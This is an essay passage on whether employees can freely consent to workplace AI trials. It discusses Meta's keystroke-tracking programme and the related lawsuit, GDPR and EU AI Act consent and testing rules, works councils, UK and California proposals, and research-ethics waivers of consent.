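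These are the opinions of 15 people at ten organisations in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, most of them researchers, designers or other professionals. One group had a single participant because the others dropped out. The participants discussed Amellio, an invented app that collects data through a work device and a wearable sensor, and none of them had to decide whether to use it. One participant saw no problem with a request that went to all staff and did not single anyone out. The study explains how a worker might feel pressed to agree, but it cannot be used to estimate how many do, and claims handlers might be more or less worried than software designers.

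Another objection is that the handlers agreed to work for the insurer under the same inequality of power, and almost nobody thinks their employment contracts are invalid. If they can consent to the job, they can consent to a drafting tool. But people can usually compare employers before taking a job, whereas someone with ten years' service, a pension and perhaps a visa has much more to lose by leaving. We also don't fully trust consent to the job. Minimum wages and safety laws exist partly because people would otherwise agree to terms that nobody should offer them.

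The objection does narrow what requires consent. The insurer can instruct handlers to use new software, just as it once told them to stop using paper files, and asking permission would wrongly suggest that they could refuse. Consent matters for what the job does not already include, such as personal surveys, screen recordings for an outside research team and the random assignment itself. The insurer should tell handlers plainly which parts of the trial are compulsory.

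Some workers do refuse, as some clinical officers apparently did in the second Penda trial, but a few refusals show only that some people could refuse, perhaps those who were most secure in their jobs or closest to leaving. High rates of agreement are just as hard to interpret. If 390 of the insurer's 400 handlers sign, we can't tell from that number whether they wanted to take part or thought it safer to agree.

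Experiments by the psychologist Vanessa Bohns suggest that people who make a request are poor judges of how free others feel to refuse it. In *If You Need Help, Just Ask* (2008), she and Francis Flynn had students ask strangers to fill in a questionnaire until five had agreed. The students expected to have to ask about 20 people but needed to ask only about 10. In *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Roseanna Sommers and Bohns asked laboratory participants to unlock their phones and hand them to an experimenter, who would search them in another room. Of 103 people, 100 agreed. Most people in a separate group, who only imagined the request, thought a reasonable person would refuse. Those who had faced the request also reported feeling less free to say no than the group that imagined it.

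In a second experiment, the experimenter told people explicitly that they could refuse. This did not significantly reduce how many complied or make them feel freer, which casts doubt on whether the standard sentence on consent forms helps. The experimenter had no power over anyone's salary, so the pressure to comply came mostly from the awkwardness of refusing. A line manager adds a good deal to that pressure. However, people may have handed over their phones because they trusted a university to behave decently. The experiments don't show how many handlers would join a trial against their wishes, but a team leader who sincerely believes that "they can always say no" is probably overestimating how easy it is to refuse.

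The insurer could measure some of this pressure directly by having team leaders ask a random half of the handlers for consent and an outside researcher ask the other half. If 95% agree in the first group and 80% in the second, being asked by a team leader instead of the researcher raised agreement by about 15 percentage points.

Finally, if workers cannot consent, it seems to follow that nobody should ask them, which is paternalistic. It treats adults who sign mortgages as unable to decide about office software, and it could deprive them of a useful tool and a say in how the company introduces it. The insurer might also respond by imposing the assistant on everybody. I find this objection persuasive against a ban on trials, but much less so against limits on who may ask. A rule that keeps team leaders from recruiting their own staff restricts the leaders, and handlers can still agree to take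 part.

The bioethicist David Resnik took roughly this middle position in *Employees as Research Participants* (2016). He accepted that researchers may enrol employees but wanted extra safeguards, especially against supervisors recruiting the people who report to them and managers learning what participants disclose. These safeguards make refusals harder to see and punish, but they do less about the awkwardness of refusing, which Bohns found even among strangers.

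### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

In 2026, Meta began collecting data from its own employees under a programme called the Model Capability Initiative, or MCI. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported in April that software on the computers of US-based staff captured mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. Meta wanted to use the data to train AI agents to operate computers the way people do. MCI is a hard case partly because it was not a field trial. It had no treatment or control group and did not measure whether AI helped anyone.

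When an employee asked about opting out of the tracking, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." He had described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them, so staff could reasonably suspect they were helping to train their replacements. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews. Platformer notes that staff in Europe were exempt because privacy and labour law there prevents such tracking.

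Under the Belmont conditions, this case is simpler than undue influence because Meta did not ask for consent. It told staff something about the purpose and they could object, but they could not decline while working on the company's laptop. An employer's ownership of the machine justifies logging activity to keep the network secure, and perhaps to measure work. It is a stretch to say that an employee who accepted a job in accounts or engineering also agreed to be a source of training data.

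Benjamin Granger, chief workplace psychologist at the survey company Qualtrics, offers another test in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026). He distinguishes monitoring, which is often secret and punitive, from listening, which a company discloses and does not use against anyone. Meta's programme would do fairly well on those two points, since Meta announced it and promised it would not affect reviews. That seems to me a weakness in the test, which doesn't cover whether anyone could refuse.

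According to Toohey (2026), in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*, more than 1,500 employees had signed a petition against the tracking by early June, and Meta told staff that they could pause collection for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Asking for an exemption still reveals to the employer who wanted one. The petition later passed 1,800 names, or a little over 2% of a workforce of about 80,000. Not signing did not necessarily mean that an employee was content, since some were outside the United States and not covered by the programme, and others may not have wanted their names on a list while Meta was cutting 8,000 jobs.

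Meta paused the programme on 22 June after an engineer discovered that anyone at the company could access the sensitive data it had collected, including private conversations (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). In September, Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and that Meta had indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The company has not explained how it used the data or whether it trained any models on them. Even if nobody deliberately breaks a promise, a company that cannot control who sees the data cannot guarantee that no manager will use them.

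### The lawsuit over the layoffs

The 26 employees filed their lawsuit on 13 July. Sellers (2026), in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*, lists the internal systems that they say contributed to the layoff selection, including dashboards of AI use, AI tools for performance reviews, and productivity scores based on keystrokes, screen content and messages. All 26 had taken protected leave, and they say the systems marked them down for it.

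Meta denies nearly all of this. A human resources director at the company said in a court declaration that business leaders chose whom to lay off based on job level, past performance ratings, tenure, location, function, skills and the efficiency of reporting lines, and that no AI made a selection decision. Wiessner reports in a Reuters analysis, *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you*, that the company also denies considering employees' AI usage when choosing whom to dismiss or reviewing performance.

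Only the complaint ties MCI's data to the layoffs. Human Resources Director's account of it describes a workforce-wide monitoring programme that Meta "later announced internally" under the MCI name. Most employees learned of the programme in April, the same week Meta confirmed the cuts, and the layoffs took effect on 20 May. If the programme had only just started, Meta could hardly have used its data to choose so many people. The claim is more plausible if Meta was collecting the data well before it told staff, as the complaint suggests. Business Standard reports that the programme began inside Meta's AI unit earlier in the year, which is consistent with some earlier collection but doesn't show that anyone used the data to choose people. The plaintiffs could also win on their claims about the other systems, even if MCI played no part.

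In July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the layoffs. He found "serious questions" about the merits but no likelihood of success. He wrote that the plaintiffs "were not in the rooms where it happened", and Wiessner reports that he felt bound to take Meta at its word because they had no evidence to rebut it. On 24 August, Orrick said they were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order either. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that he thought the claims better suited to arbitration, a private process in which the plaintiffs can ask for an independent audit of the layoff decisions. On 19 October, *Human Resources Director* still described the link between the monitoring data and the job losses as an allegation.

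Meta may well be telling the truth, but for consent it matters more that its employees cannot find out, even with lawyers and a federal judge who takes their claims seriously. Most American workers have signed arbitration agreements like theirs, and arbitration is confidential. Christine Webber, a lawyer for employees who is not involved in the case, told Reuters that a worker who proved in arbitration that a system discriminated would have "no way of sharing that information with other employees". One worker's successful challenge therefore does little to help other workers judge whether the employer keeps its promises.

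If Meta brought the programme back and made it optional, its staff would still have the leak and the layoffs fresh in their minds when deciding whether to take part. Repeating April's promise would give them little reason to feel safe refusing. They would have more reason if an outside auditor could see which managers had opened the data and had to tell the staff.

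## Legal consent and collective agreement

Meta exempted its European staff from keystroke tracking because of European privacy and labour law. European privacy regulators generally doubt that workers can freely refuse their employer, so they usually want employers to justify using staff data on grounds other than consent. But since August 2026, the European Union has also required freely given consent for certain tests of AI systems on people, including employees. Germany relies more on elected staff representatives, who have a say over technology that can monitor workers.

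### "Freely given" consent and the employer

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets an organisation use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds, including consent. An insurer that counts settled claims to work out bonuses can rely on the employment contract instead. To compare claims handlers with and without an AI assistant, it would probably rely on its "legitimate interests". It would then need a good reason to use the data, a real need for them, and a basis for thinking that the reason outweighs the interests of the people concerned.

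Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. The recitals in the regulation's preamble explain these requirements but are not binding. Under recital 42, consent is not free if people cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Under recital 43, consent should not be the legal ground for processing personal data where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation. The recital's only example of such an organisation is a public authority, so a private employer might argue that it does not apply to them.

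The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected that argument in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*. It thought employees were unlikely to feel able to refuse an employer's request, for instance to switch on workplace cameras, without fearing the consequences. The Board concluded that for most uses of staff data, the legal ground "cannot and should not be the consent of the employees". A year earlier, the Greek regulator had fined a local arm of the accountancy firm PwC €150,000, partly because it had told employees it was relying on their consent.

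The Board allowed an exception where refusing has no adverse consequences. Its example is a film crew that wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there to consent to appearing in the background, and gives anyone who declines an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building. An AI trial could meet this standard if handlers who decline keep their usual work, targets and pay.

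Germany's data protection act is a little more permissive and accepts that employees may consent freely if they gain a legal or economic advantage, or if they and the employer want the same thing. A trial of an assistant that saves handlers some typing might qualify, but a trial to find out how many fewer handlers the insurer needs would not.

Regulators' scepticism about consent protects workers from signing meaningless forms, but it can also leave them with less say. An insurer that relies on legitimate interests does not need its handlers' consent. It must tell them what data it uses and why, and if the risks are high it must assess them first, seeking the views of staff or their representatives "where appropriate". A handler can object, and the insurer must then stop using that handler's data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. But the insurer is the first to judge whether its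 reasons are compelling, whereas a handler who had consented could simply withdraw.

Consent is easier to defend when someone other than the employer collects the data, as with the survey answers in the Maastricht study of AUMOVIO. The university does not pay or promote the employees, so the power imbalance is smaller.

### Consent to test a high-risk system

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III lists by use. The entry on employment covers AI for recruitment, for decisions on promotion or dismissal, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating performance. An assistant that only drafts claims decisions is not on the list. But if its vendor built a prototype module that rated each handler's work and sent the hardest claims to the best-rated handlers,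 that module would be high-risk.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act allows the vendor to test the module on real handlers before selling it, under certain conditions. The vendor must submit a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules, and get its approval. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may therefore go ahead without any official having read the plan closely. The test can last six months, with one extension of six more, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the module's decisions.

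The people in the test must also give informed consent. Article 61 of the EU AI Act sets out what they must be told first, including the aims of the test, how long it will last and their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason and "without any resulting detriment". They receive a dated copy of their consent, and anyone who leaves can have their personal data deleted. The only exception to consent is for law enforcement, where asking people might make the test impossible, so employers must always obtain it.

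It is less clear whether the control group must consent. The Act defines a subject as a person who participates in the test. Handlers whom the module rates certainly participate, but a handler in the control group might only supply output figures for comparison. The Ottawa Statement on cluster trials counts both groups as participants. A vendor could read the Act more narrowly and seek consent only from the handlers whom the module rates.

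A lawful test of a worker-management system therefore depends on a kind of consent that European regulators think employees can rarely give. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 141* treats consent to take part in a test as "distinct from, and without prejudice to" consent to the processing of personal data. A handler's signature under Article 61 allows the vendor to try the module on that handler, but the vendor and the insurer still need a ground under the GDPR for using the data, which can be legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board took a similar view of drug trials in 2019, when it treated a patient's agreement to join as an ethical safeguard that need not be the legal ground for using the patient's data.

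The distinction means the vendor does not have to rely on doubtful consent to use the data. It does not help a handler who is afraid to refuse, because the fear is the same whichever law the form cites. It also makes the question of free consent harder to avoid, since the insurer can look for another legal ground for using the data if handlers cannot freely agree, but the vendor has no alternative to their free agreement to the test.

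Employees can plausibly give valid consent when refusing has no consequences for them, as in the film crew example. The stricter reading, that no vendor can lawfully test a worker-management system on a customer's employees, is hard to reconcile with Article 60, which opens testing to all the uses in Annex III, including employment. If consent can be valid, a market surveillance authority would have to look at how the insurer treats employees who refuse. The Act gives little guidance on this. Article 60 requires appropriate protection for people who are vulnerable because of their age or disability, but does not mention people who depend on the organisation hosting the test. The EU's regulation on clinical trials, by contrast, includes a warning to investigators about patients in a position of "institutional or hierarchical dependency". An authority could reasonably refuse to approve a plan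 in which team leaders collect the consent forms.

### Pilots of products already on sale

Articles 60 and 61 apply to tests that take place before a vendor first supplies a system in the EU, or before anyone first puts it to use. If the vendor already sells the rating module, the insurer's three-month pilot is ordinary use of a product. The insurer can randomise its handlers, collect the same data and face the same decision at the end as in a pre-market test, but neither article requires it to ask anyone's permission. The handlers might not be able to tell the two kinds of pilot apart.

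The distinction makes sense in a law about products, since Article 60 is meant to let vendors check unfinished systems against the Act's standards. It makes much less sense as protection for workers, because a bad rating can harm them as much in the product's second year as in its first month.

An employer that builds its own system counts as its provider. If the insurer wrote the rating module itself and tested it on staff before putting it into service, it would need an approved plan and the staff's consent. These articles would not have covered the trials of coding and office assistants described earlier, even if the tools had been unreleased and the Act in force, because helping someone write an email or a program is not a high-risk use.

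### What applies now and what waits until 2027

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the main duties of those who sell or use them. For the uses in Annex III, including employment, these now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the same dates. The postponement did not affect Articles 60 and 61, which have applied since 2 August 2026.

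The Omnibus also extended Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, which have their own EU safety rules. A new Article 60a lets each country decide whether to allow such tests for machinery and vehicles. Countries that do must still require informed consent, so a manufacturer would need factory workers' consent to try an AI safety system on them.

Article 26(7) of the Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, but this duty has been postponed to December 2027. Other postponed duties include assigning competent people to oversee the system. The Act's ban on AI that infers employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, has applied since February 2025.

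The delay gives vendors an easy way around the consent rules. Normally, a vendor could not sell the rating module until it met the high-risk standards, so the vendor would have a good reason to use Article 60 to test the module lawfully before then. But those standards do not apply until December 2027, so the vendor can put the module on sale today and let the insurer pilot it as a finished product, without consent under Article 61 or notice under Article 26(7).

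Under the amended Article 111, systems already on sale before 2 December 2027 are exempt from the Act's high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after that date. According to a recital, one unit sold in time is enough to exempt later units of the same type. The insurer could therefore buy an unchanged version of the module in 2029 and still owe its handlers no notice under the Act. Few vendors leave AI software unchanged for two years, so the effect of the exemption will depend largely on how large an update counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

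The GDPR still applies in the meantime, so the insurer must tell handlers how it uses their data. National labour law may require much more.

### Why one worker's consent is not enough

Suppose the insurer tries the drafting assistant in one of its two offices. All 200 handlers there consent freely, and those with the assistant settle 22 claims a day instead of 20. The company's 400 handlers currently settle 8,000 claims a day. At the new rate, 364 people could do the same work, so the insurer can cut 36 jobs. If it divides the cuts evenly between the offices, 18 of the people who lose their jobs never joined the trial.

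Workers can accept a risk to their own jobs, but they have no authority to accept one for colleagues in other offices. Better consent forms and safer ways to refuse do not solve this problem, because even perfect consent from every participant covers only the participants. The employer would need agreement from someone who can speak for the whole workforce, such as a union or a works council elected by employees.

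Refusing also does little for the individual. If one of the 200 handlers declines, the estimated gain barely changes, and the handler gives up the assistant without making anybody's job safer. Each handler may therefore have good reason to join even if all 400 would prefer that nobody did until the insurer promised something in return. A union can hold out for that promise on everyone's behalf.

The insurer might reply that the trial harms nobody because it only produces a fact. Any job losses would come from a later decision that managers are entitled to make, and that they might also make after reading a vendor's brochure or watching a competitor. Nor do researchers generally need permission from everyone whom their findings might hurt. If a study shows that a drug doesn't work, the manufacturer's staff may lose their jobs, but patients can take part in the study without those employees'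 agreement.

The insurer is right that colleagues should not be able to suppress a finding merely because it is unwelcome. But unlike the drug researchers, who do not employ the manufacturer's staff, the insurer runs the trial, decides on the jobs and asks its handlers to produce the evidence. It is reasonable for the workforce to bargain over what the insurer may do with that evidence, and this need not stop the trial. The parties could agree that for two years nobody will lose a job because of the results. If 36 handlers, or 9% of the workforce, leave in an ordinary year, the insurer could make the whole saving by not replacing them.

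### Dissenters and workers without representatives

A collective agreement can bind people who voted against it. If the handlers' union accepts the trial by 201 votes to 199, almost half of the voters will be subject to a trial they opposed. The majority can also reject the trial and deprive a handler of a tool she wanted to try. In Germany, an agreement between the employer and the works council applies directly to the employees it covers, even if they object.

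This is a strong objection to replacing individual consent with a vote, but it is much weaker if the vote and individual consent cover different matters. The union can agree on whether a trial takes place, who sees the results and what happens to jobs, since these affect everybody and cannot be settled one person at a time. Even if the union votes to hold the trial, each handler should still be able to decide for herself whether to answer a personal survey or let a researcher record her screen.

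European courts have limited what collective agreements can permit with workers' data. In 2017, a German company's works council agreed to let it use some staff data to test Workday, a personnel system. The company sent its American parent much more than the agreement allowed, including salaries, home addresses and tax numbers. An employee sued, and in December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such agreements must comply with the GDPR, so a works council cannot waive employees' data rights. Germany's Federal Labour Court awarded the employee €200 in May 2025. The sum is unlikely to deter a large company, but the case shows that a collective agreement can set terms for a software test and that one worker can enforce them.

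The objection that many workers have nobody to negotiate for them is harder to answer. About 6% of private-sector employees in the United States and roughly one in eight in Britain belong to a union. Fewer than one in ten eligible German workplaces has a works council. Large firms are far more likely to have one, but the councils cover fewer than half of private-sector employees. Agency staff, whom the insurer might cut first, may have no vote even where there is a union.

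Workers could elect representatives just for the trial, though these representatives would know less than a union official, and the insurer might influence who stands. But three elected handlers who have read the testing plan can ask about job cuts openly, which is safer than each handler raising the question alone with a manager. Where there are no representatives, an employer can still make binding promises about jobs and data before it asks anyone to join, although nobody will have bargained over them.

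### Who can stop a trial

A right to information lets workers prepare for a trial, and a right to consultation lets them argue about it before the employer decides. Only a right to withhold agreement lets them stop the trial, and few current rules or proposals include that right.

| Rule or proposal | Are workers told first? | Are they consulted? | Can they block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German co-determination on monitoring technology | Yes, through the works council | Yes | Yes, until the two sides agree or a conciliation board decides |
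| AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 (unreleased high-risk systems) | Yes | No | Individuals can refuse for themselves but cannot stop the test |
| AI Act, Article 26(7), from December 2027 | Yes | No | No |
| Britain, option A: statutory code | Expected, but no new duty | Expected, but no new duty | No |
| Britain, option B: duty to consult and negotiate | Yes | Yes | No, unless the government adds an exception for high-risk cases |
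| Britain, option C: guidance | Encouraged | Encouraged | No |
| California's four laws of September 2026 | Not about a trial | No | No |

Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technology designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The courts have long taken this to include any system capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. An employer cannot introduce such a system without the council's agreement, and the council can ask a court to stop an employer that tries. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can therefore delay a trial and shape its terms, but it has no permanent veto. It has less power over job cuts, where it can negotiate compensation but usually cannot prevent them.

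The right depends on monitoring, so a tool is not covered just because it uses AI. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court rejected a works council's emergency request to make a company block ChatGPT. Employees used the chatbot in a web browser through private accounts. The employer could not see what they typed or when they used it, and an existing agreement already covered any records the browser kept. The court also treated the company's AI guidelines as instructions about how to do the work, which an employer can issue on its own.

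The insurer could not copy this arrangement and still run its trial. It needs to know who used the assistant and how many claims each person settled, so it would have to provide company accounts or connect the tool to its records. Either would let it monitor performance. An employer that avoids co-determination by collecting no data loses most of what it needs to measure the assistant's effect. A randomised trial like this would almost certainly need the works council's agreement in a German company that has one.

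Article 26(7) of the AI Act is much weaker. It requires employers to tell workers and their representatives that they will be subject to a high-risk system, but it does not entitle anyone to a reply. A separate EU directive requires larger employers to consult on decisions likely to substantially change how they organise work. That could cover a full rollout but may not cover a three-month pilot in one office.

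The UK government is considering a stronger measure, a legal duty on employers to consult and negotiate over surveillance technology "with a view to agreement". Its programme for employment had promised that employers would do this. *Make Work Pay* (2026), a consultation that ran from 8 July to 30 September, concerns digital tools that employers use to collect or analyse information about workers, or to make decisions based on it. The consultation offers the duty as only one of three options, and the government says that doing nothing remains possible.

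Option A is a statutory code of practice. An employer that ignored it would face no penalty for that alone. But if a worker won another claim, such as unfair dismissal, a tribunal could adjust the compensation by up to 25% because the employer had unreasonably ignored the code. This might help a handler whom the insurer sacked based on trial data, but not one who just didn't want to take part. Option C, ordinary guidance, would have even less force.

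Under option B, an employer would have to consult and negotiate in good time, but could go ahead without agreement. If the employer failed to consult, a tribunal might award compensation but leave the technology in place. One possible answer to a consultation question about what should happen when representatives object is that the employer should not proceed without agreement "in specified high-risk cases". This is the only proposal in the document that would give workers a veto.

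The consultation document recommends trying a monitoring system on a group of workers and using their feedback before the wider rollout. But it also notes that employers often introduce such technology gradually, through pilots and updates, so it may be unclear when the duty to consult begins. If the duty began only at rollout, the insurer could finish its trial and calculate how many handlers it needed before talking to the union. To give the workforce any influence over the trial, the duty would have to begin before the insurer assigned anyone to a group.

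The government has said it will respond once it has analysed the replies. Hodge (2026), in *UK considers future of using workplace monitoring tools*, still described the government as weighing the question on 3 December. For now, British employers must comply with data protection, equality and employment law, but have no general duty to consult on new technology. Employees can ask their employer to set up information and consultation arrangements if at least 2% of them, and no fewer than 15 people, make the request. At the insurer, that means 15 of the 400 handlers.

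California has concentrated on what employers do with AI afterwards. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The best known, Senate Bill 947, stops employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies mainly on such a system must have a person corroborate the result with other relevant information. The employer must then notify the worker when announcing the decision and, on request, describe the data behind it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to a notice from the consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

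The law would protect a handler in California if the insurer used the trial's ratings to dismiss people automatically, but it would not require the insurer to tell handlers about the trial or let them decline. Tobey and colleagues describe a ban on retaliating against workers who use their rights under the law, and another on using automated systems to predict when workers will use their legal rights more generally and punish them for it. These bans help a worker who refuses a trial only if some other law gives a right to refuse. Federal labour law protects workers who protest together, so a joint refusal might be protected where one handler's would not.

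Two of the other laws restrict particular kinds of surveillance. Assembly Bill 1883 limits AI that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, and Assembly Bill 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who called the package a breakthrough and said employers' use of monitoring and algorithmic management had until now been "the wild west". Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reports that unions won seven of the nine AI bills they had pushed for. None of these four laws gives workers a say before an employer starts testing AI on them.

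The fourth law, Senate Bill 951, comes closest to addressing the problem of colleagues who never joined a trial. California already requires advance notice of mass layoffs, relocations and closures, and employers must now include information about AI in the notice when AI wholly or substantially caused the job losses. But a layoff generally counts as a mass layoff only if it affects at least 50 people within 30 days. If the insurer cut 36 jobs because of its trial, it would not have to give this notice, and the 18 people in the other office might never learn that the trial led to the cuts.

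## Trials run without telling or asking workers

The 18 handlers in the other office might have heard that a trial was under way. But an employer can also run a trial without telling the people in it, and researchers can study workers who never agreed to take part. There are four such practices, which differ in whether anyone changed the work for the study and in how much the workers knew.

### From old records to outright deception

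Researchers intrude least when they analyse records of a change that the employer made for its own reasons. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) used the records of 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions for a large American software company. In 2020 the company began giving agents an assistant built on OpenAI's early language model GPT-3, which suggested replies during chats with customers. Managers chose who got it and when. The agents knew about the assistant because they had to complete a three-hour training session before using it. The paper's description of the rollout doesn't mention asking agents for consent or telling them that economists would analyse 3 million chats.

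The assistant raised the number of issues that agents resolved per hour by 15%. It may also have raised their pay, since managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's earnings. Agents who had to wait for the assistant may therefore have lost money, but the company would have handed it out just as unevenly without the study. The economists were not responsible for any such losses, but their results are less certain because the assistant was not assigned by lottery. Agents who eventually got it were already resolving 2.0 issues an hour beforehand, against 1.7 for those who never did, so the paper has to compare agents with their own earlier performance.

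Researchers who change people's work can ask an ethics committee to waive consent. In 2015, the iCOMPARE trial randomly assigned 63 American training programmes for hospital doctors to keep the existing limits on shift length or drop them. The committee at the University of Pennsylvania let the trial go ahead without the trainees' consent. Trainees would almost certainly have noticed the longer shifts, but they could not decline them without leaving the programme. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained to federal regulators that exhausted trainees risked car crashes and depression. At the end of the trial, first-year trainees in the programmes that dropped the limits were more likely to be dissatisfied with their training and well-being, while the directors of those programmes were less likely to be dissatisfied with the teaching.

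In a natural field experiment, people go about their ordinary business without knowing they are in an experiment. Economists value the method because it brings random assignment into natural settings (Levitt and List, 2008, *Field Experiments in Economics*). *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports one run with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits call-centre staff in the Philippines for large foreign companies. Over three months in 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 applications, about 60% to an interview by an AI voice agent, 20% to a human recruiter and 20% to a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

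The AI agent told applicants at once that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision, and 5% ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI. Neither its opening script nor the interview invitations mentioned an experiment, so applicants did not know that their interviewer had been chosen at random. Being assigned to the AI rather than a person raised the share of applicants who got a job offer from 8.70% to 9.73%. At the higher rate, the applicants assigned to a person would have received about 140 more offers. Nobody could have been sure of this beforehand, and only 15% of the recruiters who answered a later survey expected the AI to produce more offers.

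The University of Chicago's ethics committee approved the study. According to the plan the economists published beforehand, *The Cognitive, Behavioral, and Strategic Impacts of Voice AI* (2025), the company randomised the applicants and decided how many went into each group, using code the researchers had helped to write. A university's natural field experiment usually needs a waiver or an exemption from the consent rules, because people cannot consent to a study they don't know about.

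The 131 recruiters who evaluated the applicants had more at stake in the result than most applicants did, because the AI was doing part of their job. They could see which interviews it had conducted. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that in low-wage countries an interview costs $2.48 with a human recruiter and as little as $1.30 with an AI.

Telling subjects something false goes further than not informing them. Researchers who deceive people normally owe them a debriefing, in which they explain what they studied and often let people withdraw their data. An experiment on the platform Upwork debriefed its freelancers in this way. Employers also deceive staff outside research. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent its employees an email promising a $650 holiday bonus if they filled in a form. Two days later, the roughly 500 people who had responded learned that they had failed a security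 test. The company apologised after the press found out.

The insurer might want to deceive its handlers to find out whether they check the assistant's drafts. It could plant a wrong decision in one of every 220 drafts, or about one per handler every two weeks, while letting handlers believe that every draft was meant to be correct. Over three months, that would give it about 1,200 tests across the 200 handlers in the treatment group.

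### The five conditions for a waiver

Suppose the insurer runs its trial with a university that applies the Common Rule, and they ask to tell the handlers nothing about the study. Under section 46.116(f), in the eCFR, an ethics committee can waive consent only if it finds that the research meets all of these conditions:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk. Handlers can edit or discard the drafts, so the assistant itself is unlikely to harm them. The risk to their jobs is harder to judge.
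2. The researchers could not practicably do the research without the waiver. Emailing 400 people is easy, and the second Penda trial managed to ask clinical officers and thousands of patients. The insurer's only serious argument is that asking would spoil the result. HHS's *Informed Consent and Waiver of Consent*, advice to the health department from an expert committee, treats consent as the default, so the insurer should have to show why no more open design would work.
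3. If the research uses identifiable information, the researchers could not practicably do it without that information. The university needs to follow each handler's output over time, but it can do so with codes if the insurer keeps the key. The committee should turn down a request for names.
4. The waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare. An American handler has no general right to refuse new software, so the waiver takes away little that the law gives her. In Germany, a secret trial would probably violate the works council's right to agree beforehand, which an ethics committee has no power to waive. The GDPR also requires employers to tell staff how they use personal data, so complete secrecy is hard to achieve lawfully anywhere in the EU.
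5. Whenever appropriate, the subjects get further relevant information afterwards. The insurer could easily tell the handlers once the trial was over. It might prefer to keep quiet because it is planning another trial, but that is a poor reason. The condition does not oblige anyone to let handlers withdraw their data.

The insurer would probably fail the practicability requirement even if it met all the others. A committee might still agree to let it withhold a few details, which is a much smaller request.

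### Is a trial that may cost jobs "minimal risk"?

The Common Rule defines minimal risk as harm or discomfort no more likely or severe than people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. In the earlier example, a successful trial allowed the insurer to cut 36 of its 400 jobs. The university could argue that the trial still posed minimal risk, because employers often reorganise and job loss is an ordinary risk of employment. It could add that, under the rule, committees should disregard "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". On this view, the trial measures how many claims people settle, and any job cuts are a later use of that knowledge.

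Neither argument is convincing. If the committee uses the handlers' own working lives as its standard, researchers may impose more risk on workers whose jobs are less secure. A 9% chance of losing one's income is also a serious risk, however common layoffs are. The rule's only example of a long-range effect is a possible effect on public policy. It makes sense to stop a committee from blocking a study of unemployment benefits because a politician might one day misuse the findings. The case is very different when an insurer cuts its own subjects' jobs three months after a trial that it sponsored in order to make that decision.

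A better argument for calling the risk minimal is that the definition covers only harm that researchers anticipate "in the research", and a handler faces much the same job cuts whether or not she takes part. But refusing to take part does not protect her from those cuts, so a committee that accepted this argument would still have to ask what other protection she has.

The committee can deal with this by attaching conditions to its approval. If the insurer promises in writing that for two years nobody will lose a job because of the results, and the university keeps individual figures from managers, the remaining risk is small enough to call minimal. Without such promises, a committee could call the risk minimal only by leaving out the harm that worries handlers most.

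### The case for keeping quiet

The scientific argument for secrecy is that asking for consent changes what people do. John List, an economist at the University of Chicago, defended experiments without consent for this reason in *Informed Consent in Social Science* (2008). Researchers testing whether used-car dealers charge customers more because of their race can hardly ask the dealers' permission first. List still wanted ethics committees to weigh the possible harms. The insurer's problem is milder, since its handlers have no wrongdoing to hide. But if the control group speeds up because it knows about the trial, the insurer could still reject a useful tool.

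Another argument is that the insurer could give the assistant to all 400 handlers without testing it or asking anyone. A trial exposes only half of them to the assistant's faults and lets the insurer find out whether it works. It seems odd to require consent for the trial when the riskier full rollout needs none.

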